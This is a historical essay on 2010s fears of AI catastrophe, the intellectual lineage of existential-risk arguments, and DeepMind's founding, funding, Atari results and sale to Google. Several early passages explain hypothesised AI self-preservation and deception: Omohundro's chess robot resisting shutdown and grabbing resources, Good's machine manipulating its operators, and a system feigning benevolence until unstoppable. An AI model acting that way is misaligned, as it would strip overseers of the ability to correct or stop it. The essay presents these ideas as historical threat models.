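# Fear of AI catastrophe and the race to build AGI first in the 2010s

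## What AGI and existential risk meant, and how this history is known

In the 2010s a small number of technology founders and investors came to think that computers would one day outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking, and that human extinction might follow. Several of them responded by founding companies to build such a machine themselves, and each new company added a competitor to a race that its founders said they feared. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, largely so that Google would not be the only one to build such a machine. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic.

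People have argued ever since, in books and finally in court, over how sincere the fear was and how useful it was to those who voiced it. Judging that requires knowing exactly what they feared. The founders took their ideas from a small literature, most of it written outside university computer science departments, that was more or less complete by 2010.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The AI programs of 2010 each did one job, so a program that played grandmaster chess could not sort mail. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he was editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a better title because he knew this one was too controversial. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not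 love it but preferred it to the other suggestions. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the phrase in 1997 in an article on nanotechnology and international security.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. DeepMind and OpenAI both named AGI as their goal, and many people in this history expected superintelligence to follow, perhaps very soon after.

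An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A thinning ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can cope with it. He classed even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as recoverable, though horrible. Humanity cannot recover from an existential disaster, but such a disaster need not kill anyone. A tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would qualify. The founders' later quarrels about an "AGI dictatorship" therefore belong under existential risk, along with their talk of extinction.

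Bostrom also set a low bar for what counts as an existential risk. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because the people deciding at the time could not be sure. By this standard, AI could deserve serious effort even if it was neither close nor likely to destroy humanity. So could many other risks. Bostrom's list of possible causes of sudden extinction, ranked roughly by probability, put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He warned against reading much into the order.

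### The argument for catastrophe, as of about 2010

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) traces the fear of machines taking control to 1863, when Samuel Butler called for people to destroy every machine before machines dominated the planet. Luke Muehlhauser, who posted it as lukeprog, ran one of the organisations described below. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. By 2010 the fear had become an argument with separate steps, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

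The idea starts with I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote this line usually drop its ending, where Good adds that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

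Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. Barrat found an unpublished biographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back. Barrat presents this as a late change of heart, but earlier passages collected by Muehlhauser make it look less sudden. In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to extermination, depending on whether people gave the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained that cutting the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good had considered both outcomes possible since at least 1959, and seems to have changed his mind about the odds.

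In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing effects on the speed of an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy improvements come first and the later ones get harder. They expected the first effect to be stronger. They thought the obstacle to powerful AI was software, so by the time someone wrote the right program there would be plenty of spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason to think that human intelligence is near any ceiling, since humans are only the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation. The resulting scenario, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for others to respond, is called a hard takeoff.

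People in the same circle disputed this. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length online in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. This disagreement mattered more than any other for the history of the companies. If progress is gradual and widely shared, who reaches AGI first matters only moderately. But if takeoff is hard, the winner could become a singleton, a single decision-making power with no rival, and the character of whoever owns the winning project would matter enormously. The case for beating a rival to AGI relies on something close to a hard takeoff.

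The fear of an intelligence explosion depended on the possibility that very intelligent machines would not be kind. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the usual argument for this possibility the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill serves one purpose as well as another, so a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently powerful mind would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom answered that even if such truths exist, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty makes them compelling. Mark Waser, by contrast, had argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

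Bostrom himself said that the thesis is a claim about what is possible. It does not show that any machine people actually build will have alien goals. The argument needs a further premise to show that. Yudkowsky and colleagues supplied one by arguing that human values change and are too complicated for anyone to write down by looking inward. They noted that a machine loyal to the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

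Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained how strange goals could make an AI dangerous in a ten-minute talk at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the harmless example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. More computing power, energy and matter would help it play, so it has reason to acquire them, even if they belong to someone else. It also has reason to protect its goal from tampering, since it would stop pursuing chess if someone reprogrammed it to care about something else. Nobody has to program these tendencies in. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, called them "drives" and said they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

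Bostrom adopted the idea under the name instrumental convergence but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He observed that people have no drive to file their tax returns, yet most do it because so many other plans go wrong if they don't. He also listed exceptions; for instance, an agent might change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust.

In this argument, a superintelligent system could cause human extinction without malice, by diverting the energy and materials people need to some other purpose. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that such a system might imitate benevolence until it was too strong to stop. This is the most awkward part of the argument, because good behaviour by a weak system, the obvious test, would prove little about a strong one. No test was possible in 2010 anyway, and the whole case rested on philosophy and economics, because machines with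 a stable goal and the ability to plan in the world at large did not exist.

Hardly any of this literature concluded that people should refuse to build AGI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested global restrictions in 2000. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive edge it would give. They proposed instead to build "Friendly AI", a machine designed to have benevolent aims and keep them as it rewrites itself. They hoped that researchers could verify a program's aims by inspecting its code, an approach that suited hand-written software better than the neural networks that DeepMind and OpenAI went on to train. They also cited Carl Shulman's warning that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an AI arms race. Other writers had long assumed that the machine would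 be built. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1966 author who argued that some nation would surely build a superhuman machine because the first to do so would dominate the rest, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said in 1988 that humanity had very little choice. So the founders of the 2010s inherited arguments that the race was dangerous and that staying out of it would achieve nothing.

### Who believed it

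Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but he later came to see the danger and redirected the institute to work on it. "Singularity" was a popular term for Good's intelligence explosion and whatever lay beyond it. The 2010 paper is partly a recruiting document. It says the institute was too small to do the research it called for, and invites co-authors and visiting fellows. The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, annual conferences for researchers, futurists and wealthy enthusiasts. Omohundro presented an early form of his argument at the 2007 summit in San Francisco. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which brought the same concerns into a university.

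Many of these people had met on the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Extropians were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. Muehlhauser says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed publicly ideas that had first come up on the list. Subscribers agreed to keep its early messages private, so historians probably can't trace part of the origin of these ideas.

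These writers formed a close circle. Omohundro credited Shulman with improvements to his argument, Yudkowsky and colleagues built on Omohundro and Bostrom, and Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among strangers would be.

Most AI researchers avoided these ideas. Researchers in their field had promised thinking machines in the 1950s and failed to build them, and a scientist who spoke of human-level AI in 2010 risked looking like a crank. Goertzel's worry about the title "Real AI" illustrates the mood. In 2009 a panel convened by the field's main American society reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, though its members thought the subject deserved more research. Outsiders could be ruder, as when a journalist who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 cited him in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the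 Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* as an example of a smart person with preposterous beliefs, alongside a distinguished geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

### The word "doomer"

Nobody called these people AI doomers at the time. In the 2000s, "doomer" was slang on peak oil internet forums for people who expected industrial society to collapse. Its first use for AI is hard to date, but that use became common in 2023, during the arguments that followed ChatGPT's release. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted "doomers" as the term that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wanted AI built faster and without limits, used for his opponents.

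The word "doomer" is misleading when applied to the 2010s, partly because it is anachronistic but more because it implies that someone expects doom. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the point was "not to wallow in gloom and doom", and the Singularity Institute said in 2010 that it did not see its job as predicting whether things would go well or badly. Both thought the same technology might cure diseases and make life far richer. Most importantly here, the label hides the fact that many of the people who feared AI were also building it. It still fit poorly in 2024, when Axios listed Altman and Dario Amodei, who both ran leading AI companies, among the signatories of a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

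### What the evidence is worth

Most people with inside knowledge of these events had money or their reputations at stake, so it matters when they spoke and to whom.

The first source is emails and messages from the time. Many became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in 2026, but they were not written for a courtroom. They are good evidence of what someone said on a given day and weaker evidence of what he believed. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, for example, he was asking a very rich man for help and had good reason to dwell on what worried Musk. Interested parties also chose which messages to release, and the copies do not always match. In the court's version of a 2017 email, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever describes weighing a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement"; the version on OpenAI's website has "even the non-solicit agreement".

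Witnesses at the trial testified under oath and faced hostile questioning, but they were recalling conversations from about a decade earlier, after years of public feuding, and some of them badly wanted to win the case. Their testimony is most believable when it hurts their own side. When a witness's testimony about what he said in 2015 contradicts his own email, the email is more reliable.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, draws on interviews with Hassabis. It gets closer to his thinking than any other book, but because it relies on him, it often repeats his own account of his motives and of his rivals' bad faith. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk has the same strength and weakness. Keach Hagey interviewed Altman for *The Optimist* (2025), while Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025) without OpenAI's cooperation and relied more on people who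 had worked there. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows Altman and Hassabis as rivals. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) has the advantage that he did his interviews before ChatGPT and the lawsuit, when his subjects had less reason to revise their stories. The accounts differ even on basic chronology. Isaacson dates Musk's quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity, to 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. Metz and his colleagues at the New York Times place it at Musk's birthday party in 2015, a few months before OpenAI began.

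## 2009–2013: DeepMind is founded by people who feared superintelligence

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg left the best evidence of what he feared, because he wrote it down before he had a company to promote. Legg, a New Zealander, had worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI firms, before he returned to university for a doctorate. His thesis at the University of Lugano, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly mathematics about AIXI, an imaginary agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI learns to act as well as any general-purpose agent could, but nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power.

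Legg used the same ideas to express an agent's intelligence as a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the sum runs over all such environments. An agent scores well by earning reward in many different environments, with simple ones counting the most, so a grandmaster-level chess program scores badly. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it gave Legg a goal, which was to build a general learner that seeks reward.

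In the last chapter, Legg asked whether anyone should build a superintelligent machine. He claimed only that nobody could rule out AGI, and gave no date or probability for it. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, roughly ten times what the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could perform, but said his estimate might be a hundred times too low. Since the effects of a superintelligent machine would be immense, he thought even a small chance of one justified preparing early. The result might be great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He closed by quoting Lord Acton's remark about absolute power and said that a superintelligent machine would come close to having such power.

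Legg had ties to the Singularity Institute. He called it perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. After he finished his thesis, he won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, according to The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, a notice for one of his talks.

### The lecture and the founders

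By 2009 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, was there too. He had designed video games and run his own studio before earning a doctorate on memory and imagination. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, the two were brought together by a lecture Legg gave that year on machines that might subjugate or annihilate humanity.

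An eyewitness described what may be the same lecture. On the afternoon of Halloween 2009, Legg spoke to about fifty people at a meeting of the UK Transhumanist Association at Birkbeck College. Two days later, Wood (2009) wrote up the final slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s ordinary desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for layered neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how brains learn from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, where an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent. Legg expected there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

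Wood considered moving researchers from AGI to safety, but thought it would be very hard because they worked independently all over the world. He also thought it reckless to hope that AGI would take longer. Legg responded to the problem by starting a company.

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on conflict resolution. He brought experience of organisations and negotiation, and he worried more about inequality and the misuse of power than about runaway machines. Hassabis's early fears are harder to establish, since the main evidence is what he told interviewers much later. The safest conclusion is that one of DeepMind's founders had publicly predicted a possible catastrophe and the other two took him seriously enough to go into business with him.

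Legg's fears about AGI first helped him choose colleagues. He later told TIME that he often raised AGI and its dangers with people to see how they would react, since many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

### Legg's dates and odds

In a late 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had now worked out a probability distribution, in which 2025 was still the most likely year but the average was 2028 because of a long tail of late dates. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), a blogger's summary of the forecast, gives Legg's 90% confidence interval as 2018 to 2036.

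In 2011 Legg answered questions from Alexander Kruel, who was emailing researchers about AI risk. He published the replies on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had started around 2009, where they are collected as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, after Kruel's username. Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe interfered. His median estimate had hardly changed since 2009, but he now gave a long delay a higher probability.

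These dates were early even among enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 people at the 2009 conference on AGI. Their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to convince people in conversation that it is human, was 2040. Michael Littman, a machine learning professor who also answered Kruel, gave 2062 as his date for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

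Legg was much less precise about the danger. Kruel asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly made AI. Legg replied that if this meant extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anyone had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had already built the AI badly, so these figures are not his overall odds of doom. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He thought prolonged human suffering unlikely, because a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

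Two of Legg's other answers help explain DeepMind. Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build it. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody could make a thing safe without knowing how it would work. He also worried that once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. DeepMind was already a year old, but Kruel did not mention it when he introduced Legg.

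### The singleton plan

If researchers can't make AGI safe until they know roughly what it looks like, someone has to build most of it first. Hassabis hoped the best researchers in the world would do this together on one team, which would be a singleton in the sense used earlier. They would pull ahead of everyone else and, when AGI was within reach, withdraw from public view to make it safe before releasing it.

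Mallaby describes the plan in *The Infinity Machine*, which a LessWrong *Book review* quotes at length. Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", Mallaby writes, but he shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. He sometimes talked about gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, and to the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a gifted child trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis identified strongly with the child.

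Shortly before, Legg had argued for something quite different. In an August 2009 blog post, which a LessWrong reader later shared as *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he criticised what he took to be the Singularity Institute's view that only a centrally coordinated project could be safe. Betting on one horse, he wrote, "spells almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation, run like a venture capital firm, that would back several teams and drop those that got nowhere. It would work on general safety ideas in the background until one team made serious progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. The singleton plan also left the concentrated safety work until late, but it put all the researchers on one project.

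The plan depended on a clear lead. A team could stop to work on safety for two years only if it was at least two years ahead of everyone else, and Legg's own Halloween scenario had many groups arriving at about the same time. A hard takeoff would make even a short lead decisive, but it would also leave almost no time for the safety work that the lead was meant to allow. Legg doubted that the machine would at first take off by itself. He told Kruel that the people who understood a human-level AGI would probably scale it up, and that nobody knew how fast it could improve after that. Slower improvement would give the team more time to work on safety, but it would also give rivals time to catch up.

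It also depended on secrecy, which is difficult for a start-up. DeepMind had to tell investors what it was doing to raise money, and investors could tell others. Musk boasted to Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind, and the *Book review* treats that boast as a possible reason for Google's interest in buying the company. Scientists also want to publish and can leave for another employer. Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, which had an army and wartime censorship to keep its secrets.

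Trust was probably the plan's weakest point. Every capable researcher and every rich backer had to accept that Hassabis and his colleagues should decide what happened to the most powerful technology ever made. Anyone who doubted them had a reason to start a second project, which would destroy the lead. A person could have this doubt without thinking badly of Hassabis, since Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt applies to good people too. The fear of AGI thus worked against the plan, because people who expected AGI to be more powerful were less willing to leave it to someone else.

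Even a loyal and discreet team would have had to recognise the right moment to stop and then solve the safety problem in the time available. Legg had predicted that there would be no practical theory to draw on.

### The first investors

DeepMind's first large backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel had helped start the Singularity Summit in 2006, and both Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, writes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Hassabis went to Thiel's mansion after the summit and asked him for money to start the company, and that Thiel invested $1.85 million. In Metz's version, Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, which Thiel also played seriously. He talked in particular about the tension between the bishop and the knight, and waited until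 the next day to pitch the company.

Thiel knew the arguments about catastrophe well and had funded discussion of them, but the reasons given for his decisions about DeepMind are about its merits as an investment. According to the *Book review*, he was comfortable backing the company in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have done so. By late 2012 he no longer was, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understandably finds the second complaint bizarre for 2012. But an investor looking for neglected bargains might well leave once others start to bid, while someone trying to steer the company towards safety would have had more reason to stay.

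Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, wanted influence over safety. According to Salon, Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced him that AGI could wipe out humanity, and he invested in DeepMind in 2011. That May, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned him by telephone about the Singularity Institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), a paraphrased transcript that both men edited, Tallinn put "the probability of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is trying to save his life and does not much care whether the cure has commercial by-products.

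According to Isaacson's biography, Hassabis visited Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2012, and Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to his list of threats. Musk thought it over and put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. In a 2014 television interview, he likewise said that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. That claim was easy to make, because Google had bought the company by then and he had already made money. But it fits with his attempt to buy DeepMind himself once he learned that Google wanted it.

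Hassabis had raised money from one man by describing a danger and from another by sharing his interest in chess. None of the three investors could control the company. As minority shareholders, they could ask awkward questions and read the reports, but they couldn't make the founders stop their work or prevent them from selling the company.

### Reinforcement learning and the Atari result

DeepMind's technical approach followed from Legg's definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to earn reward in many environments, the obvious way to build it is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The main difficulty is that rewards often come late, so the program has to work out which of its earlier actions led to them.

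One solution is to have the program learn from its own changing predictions. It estimates how much reward lies ahead, takes a step, and then corrects the estimate based on what happened. Legg had worked on this in his thesis, where he and Hutter found a way to set the size of each correction automatically. He tested their method on a toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid while a simulated wind blows it off course. The method did slightly better than Q-learning, a standard method that he had spent a good deal of time tuning by hand. The grid was so small that the program could keep a separate estimate for every square and every move.

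That is impossible with a television picture, because there are far too many possible screens to list. In December 2013 a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih published a solution in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the list with a neural network. The network took in the last four frames of a video game, shrunk and turned grey, and produced a number for each joystick action, its estimate of the future score if the player took that action now. After each move, training nudged the estimate towards

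r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for taking action a′ on the next screen s′, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes moved at random, so that it would discover things it had not tried.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable, partly because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and a network that learns from them in order tends to fixate on whatever is happening at the time. Mnih's team stored the most recent million frames of experience and trained the network on random samples from this memory. They used the same network design and the same learning settings for seven games on the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, and told the program nothing about the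 rules. These were the average scores, next to those of an expert human player who had practised each game for about two hours:

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
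| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program beat the human at three games, including Breakout and Pong, which mostly reward quick reactions. It lost badly at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which the team thought were harder because they require a longer-term strategy. It outscored earlier learning programs on six of the seven games, even though those programs had generally had more help from their designers.

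Legg had told Kruel in 2011 that he would think human-level AI was near if a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw input and transfer what it understood from one to another. The Atari program met part of this description. It learned from the screen, but seven games are not a very wide range, and each game needed a newly trained network, so nothing transferred from one to another. It also had nothing like the long-range plans that Omohundro and Bostrom had worried about. The company was valuable because one method could learn to play different games from pixels, without any built-in knowledge of them. A buyer could hope to use the method on problems unrelated to games, and Google bought DeepMind the following month.

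### The case against the worried investors

In Salon, Torres bluntly criticizes people who feared AGI for paying to bring it closer, arguing that those who wanted to reduce the danger could have begun by not taking part. Torres writes that without the Singularity Summit, DeepMind might not have started, or at least not when it did. Altman, partly to tease Yudkowsky, has similarly credited him with helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion.

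Tallinn had set out his side of the argument in 2011, long before Torres wrote. He told Karnofsky that "the world needs many more safety-conscious research groups", whether commercial or not, and that he knew of only two to five. He thought the researchers most likely to make important discoveries were neuroscientists and people at AGI start-ups, a description that fits DeepMind. In an email a few days later, he explained that safety research could make it more likely that a friendly AI would come first. He assumed, in other words, that someone would build AGI, and he thought that trying to influence who built it and how well they understood the danger was much better than doing nothing.

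Tallinn's assumption was partly reasonable. Google was already working on AGI in 2011, as he pointed out to Karnofsky, and DeepMind's founders were committed to building it before they met him. His refusal to invest would not have ended the field. But this defence could be used to excuse almost any investment, since somebody else might always build AGI. It also leaves out that a company attracts competitors when it shows AGI to be a serious commercial prospect, and some of them may care less about safety. Tallinn's argument works only if the careful group stays both ahead and in charge, and DeepMind's founders gave up control of their company less than three years after his conversation with Karnofsky.

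Dario Amodei, then a young scientist, was also on the call and had raised a more basic doubt. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the bomb might not exist or might look very different from what they imagined. He said the actions they associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". Ten years later, Tallinn led the first big investment in Amodei's AI company, Anthropic.

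## 2012–2014: Google's AI ambitions and the purchase of DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Google co-founder Larry Page had been describing artificial intelligence as the company's final goal for more than thirteen years. In an interview transcribed in Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, and dated by Fortune (2025) to October 2000, Page, whose father had been a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence, said that AI "would be the ultimate version of Google". He said a perfect search engine would have to understand everything on the web and know exactly what the user wanted, which he thought would obviously be AI. Google was nowhere near that, he said, but could keep getting a little closer.

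Page kept returning to the idea. According to a book in O'Reilly's online library, he told a Stanford audience in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". In 2006 he told a Google conference in London that search was perhaps 5% of the way there, according to Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind*. *Google Founder* (2007), a partial transcript of a talk to American scientists, quotes him as saying that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale and that it was closer than most people thought. He also guessed that the brain's program is fairly simple and that intelligence depends mostly on the amount of computation. That belief suited Google, which had a great many computers, and DeepMind and OpenAI later did well by acting on it.

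Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who had once employed Legg, gave a talk at Google a few months later and looked for signs of such a project, but found none. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) retold from memory a joke that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had made when introducing him. In the joke, Page asked Norvig whether they should be doing something about human-level AI, so Norvig entered it in the company's planning software for the year 2030. Within an hour, somebody had added a Macintosh version, due ninety days after the original.

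Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. Its managers hired for programming skill and its researchers relied on huge amounts of data, while he believed that AGI needed a deeper understanding of thought. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would be by buying one. Goertzel was not neutral, since he ran a small AGI company and admitted that Google's lack of interest suited him. But his account fits the products Google was selling at the time.

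Google became more ambitious after Page returned as chief executive in 2011. That year it started Google Brain, a project to train very large neural networks in its data centres, and parts of this work were soon used for speech recognition on Android phones. In December 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularised the idea of the singularity, as a director of engineering. His job was to help computers understand ordinary language, which Google needed for search regardless of its views on the singularity. But because Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, hiring him also looked like an endorsement of his beliefs.

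Page had a real and long-standing interest in AGI, but almost everything Google was known to be doing about it before 2014 was also product research. The two were easy to combine because Page defined AI as the perfect answer to any query. Google could improve its speech recogniser, for example, without anyone having to decide whether the work was a step towards AGI.

### The auction for Hinton

Good AI researchers suddenly became very expensive to hire at the end of 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Most AI researchers had long since given up on neural networks. Programs could suggest five labels for each picture, and theirs won easily, missing the right label about 15% of the time,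 compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join it. Hinton declined, but the offer made him realise he had no idea what the three of them were worth. After consulting lawyers, he decided to find out by auctioning them as a company. This account comes from *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews and on documents from the auction. The sale took place that December from a hotel room in Harrah's casino at Lake Tahoe (Metz, 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*).

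Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid in the auction, but DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction. The bids were still rising, but he and his students wanted to work for Google.

Google had paid almost $15 million per person for a company with no product. The three richest bidders all ran search engines and could immediately use a program that identified what was in a photograph, so the purchase looks like a bet on AGI only in hindsight. Page had talked about AI as Google's ultimate form, but Baidu was willing to pay nearly as much without saying anything similar about itself.

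### Why DeepMind sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the talent race convinced him that he had to sell. This was probably because the singleton plan required the best researchers to work on one team, and DeepMind had just learned that it couldn't outbid Google for three of them. It might soon have trouble keeping the ones it had.

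In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, Hodson disputes that Hassabis had to sell, writing that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Both accounts could be right, since a company can have enough money for a year but too little to compete with Google for a decade. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby likewise says that Hassabis sold because he understood how much the race would cost. Mallaby may be relying partly on hindsight, since he offered this explanation after Google's money had helped DeepMind catch up with OpenAI.

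By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted DeepMind. Page had seen its program play Atari games. According to Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Page had also heard about DeepMind from Musk, who may therefore have helped bring about the sale he later tried to stop.

Hassabis and his co-founders set two conditions for selling DeepMind: nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would have to oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money for themselves but refused the conditions. Google accepted them.

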